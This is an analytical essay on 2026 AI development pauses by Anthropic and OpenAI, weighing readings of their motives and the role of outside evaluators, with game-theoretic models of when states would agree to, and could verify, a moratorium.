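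Investors had good reason to doubt that any slowdown would last. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported Anthropic's statement that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier. Some analysts told Wang and Soni that no leading laboratory would slow down and give its rivals an advantage. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

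Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November. The rise is hard to interpret. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay a month earlier, so attentive investors should already have allowed for one. At most, the rise suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to do the company serious harm.

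Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the pauses. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Amodei was proposing to slow a race he was winning. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted companies to do much more, and asked Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everyone joined it.

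### Four ways to read the pauses

The simplest reading is that Anthropic paused out of caution. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, then began moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If Anthropic had only wanted a headline, it would have had little reason to reassign its senior engineers. But the effort was modest, since 100 people is about 2% of its staff of about 5,300. In a sample week in July, Anthropic had devoted about 6% of its research computing to safety.

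The response-to-failure reading fits OpenAI's two pauses best, because both followed breaches that the company acknowledged. It also fits Anthropic's August pause. Amodei denied that an incident caused the November delay, but he disclosed that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. As with Netherton's leaking dredger, this disclosure is better evidence of good intentions than of competence.

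Tech Trenches favours a commercial reading, based largely on dates. Amodei's first essay came ten days before Anthropic released a new model, and his second came eleven days after its shares began trading. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had so much news that autumn. It released models on 22 September and 9 November, published its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. A random date from September to November had a 77% chance of falling within eleven days of one of these four events.

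The blog's better argument is that Anthropic's products kept arriving on time while the delay affected a training run that outsiders could not see. But Anthropic had already raised $81 billion when Amodei published his second essay. If he had wanted to use the delay to sell the shares, he would probably have promoted it before the sale. Instead, the company listed it then as a risk to revenue.

The developers may also have paused to press for regulation. Amodei wanted Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and OpenAI asked for common standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused an Anthropic co-founder of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit established companies and burden newcomers. In *White House feud with Anthropic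 reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

Asking for a law does not show which of them was right. A company willing to slow down if its rivals did has a strong reason to want a rule that binds everyone, and so does a company hoping the paperwork will keep out competitors. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Washington is more revealing. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei's November essay defended the states' freedom to go further. Soon after the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy official promised to change that part.

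The four pauses call for more than one reading. OpenAI's look mainly like repairs. Caution explains Anthropic's November delay reasonably well, but the company could also have hoped for favourable rules and good publicity.

### Cost, visibility and the end date

A pause made out of restraint credibly signals that a company is careful only if a less careful company would have found it harder to pause. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause would use up about half of a three-month lead over OpenAI, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese developers.

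The effect on revenue is harder to judge. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so releasing a model late could be expensive. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. If growth continued at that rate and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower. The loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic went on improving and selling other models. Outsiders also can't rule out that the chips or data for the new run would have been late anyway.

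Anthropic gives up even less with the 14-day wait. If it trained a new frontier model every ten weeks, the rule would keep each one out of capabilities research for a fifth of the time before its successor arrived, and researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. But the rule restricts something the company values highly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI. He also concluded that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later Anthropic announced a delay that did not depend on anyone else, so a rival that had shared his view should have come to see Anthropic as more willing to act alone.

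That inference assumes that the delay was real. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus. The sentence in the risk factors is therefore better evidence of a delay than the essay. The 14-day wait has no such backing, and Amodei did not say that anyone would check it.

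The proposed remedy is embedded evaluators, who, according to Amodei, could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. An evaluator who was inside the company before the schedule changed could confirm that November had been the planned date, look at what the computing clusters were used for in December, and record which projects used a new model during its first 14 days.

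Early experience with outside evaluators has been mixed. METR, an American research group that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The finding was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, which suggests that evaluators can publish unwelcome results. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect.

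Rivals would also have to trust the evaluators. A company that invites evaluators in can later ask them to leave, just as Russia ended the inspections under New START. A pledge to admit evaluators is still worth more than a pledge to be careful, because the public would notice if the company withdrew it.

Each company alone decided when its pause would end. OpenAI would resume when it was confident in its safeguards, and Anthropic would extend its delay beyond January if it was not satisfied. Like Netherton, a company that cannot name a date could still publish the tests its new safeguards must pass and let an evaluator judge the results. OpenAI suggested something similar for the industry when it proposed basing the first shared threshold on how well people can monitor a model.

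### When states would choose a moratorium

Most objections to a longer pause concern competition between countries, since a government that restrains its own companies may fall behind a foreign rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when a state would stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest alone. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

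In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. Pausing removes the risk of catastrophe from a state's own development but makes that state less likely to win. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it develops, which would harm both states. The outcome depends on the gap between the two states, how much of the benefit the winner keeps, how uncertain the technology is, and C, the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win.

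The following example simplifies the model. Suppose the states are equally capable, a safe win is worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. If only one state races, it wins 80% of the time. The cells show a state's expected payoff from each choice.

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12C |
| It races | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Roussel and colleagues distinguish three situations by the value of C. In Preemption, where C is below 1.5, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Safe Harmony, where C is above 7.5, each does better by pausing even if the other races, because the danger added by joining the race outweighs the benefit. In Trust, where C is between these values, each does better by matching the other's choice.

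A convincing pause can do the most good under Trust, because each state's best choice there depends on what it expects the other to do. Under Preemption, if one state proved it had stopped, its rival would only learn that it could pull ahead. A smaller prize for winning also helps. If the loser of a safe race kept 0.3 of the benefit, the two thresholds in this example would fall to 0.75 and about 5.

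When one state is ahead, the model allows a fourth situation, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the other races to overtake it. Applied to companies, this might match the worry that Anthropic and OpenAI would slow down while less careful developers caught up.

The key factor in the model is how large each government believes C to be. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited at present, but cite public letters and polls as signs that leaders will come to take the danger more seriously. In one of those polls, 64% of Americans did not want anyone to develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. This is the weakest step in their argument, because public worry is only indirect evidence of what a president would do. The model also leaves out the problem of checking whether a rival has paused.

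### How long verified restraint could last

Gan (2026) addresses that problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower that have agreed to pause under inspection, and asks how long each can safely keep the agreement. Each country must be able to discover a secret restart by the other and respond before losing its position.

In Gan's example, the follower begins six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If only the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. Applied loosely to 2026, the example suggests that American developers would have kept their lead over Chinese ones after a six-week delay.

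A joint pause becomes harder to keep as it goes on, even if nobody cheats. Both countries keep installing chips, and in the example their capacity for research doubles every year. The time a follower would need to reach the leader's frozen position after restarting in secret therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, inspections have to become more intensive, and eventually their burden outweighs what a country gains from the agreement.

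| Version of Gan's example | How long both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections at half the cost | 31.8 months |
| Inspections at twice the cost | They would never begin |

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. Gan assumed values for what each country would gain from cooperating, and took several inputs from a scenario in which unrestrained development leads to catastrophe 75% of the time. As in most of the games described earlier, refusing to cooperate is also an equilibrium.

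The results are still discouraging for close rivals. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to each other than that, so an agreement between them would probably need evaluators with better access than either company has allowed so far. Gan also counts only the money and effort that inspections take, not the security risk of letting inspectors in. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the comparable risk is exposing the trade secrets that both have been protecting from their evaluators.

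A lasting pause therefore depends on making inspection cheap and acceptable before the pause begins. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to start preparing such measures.
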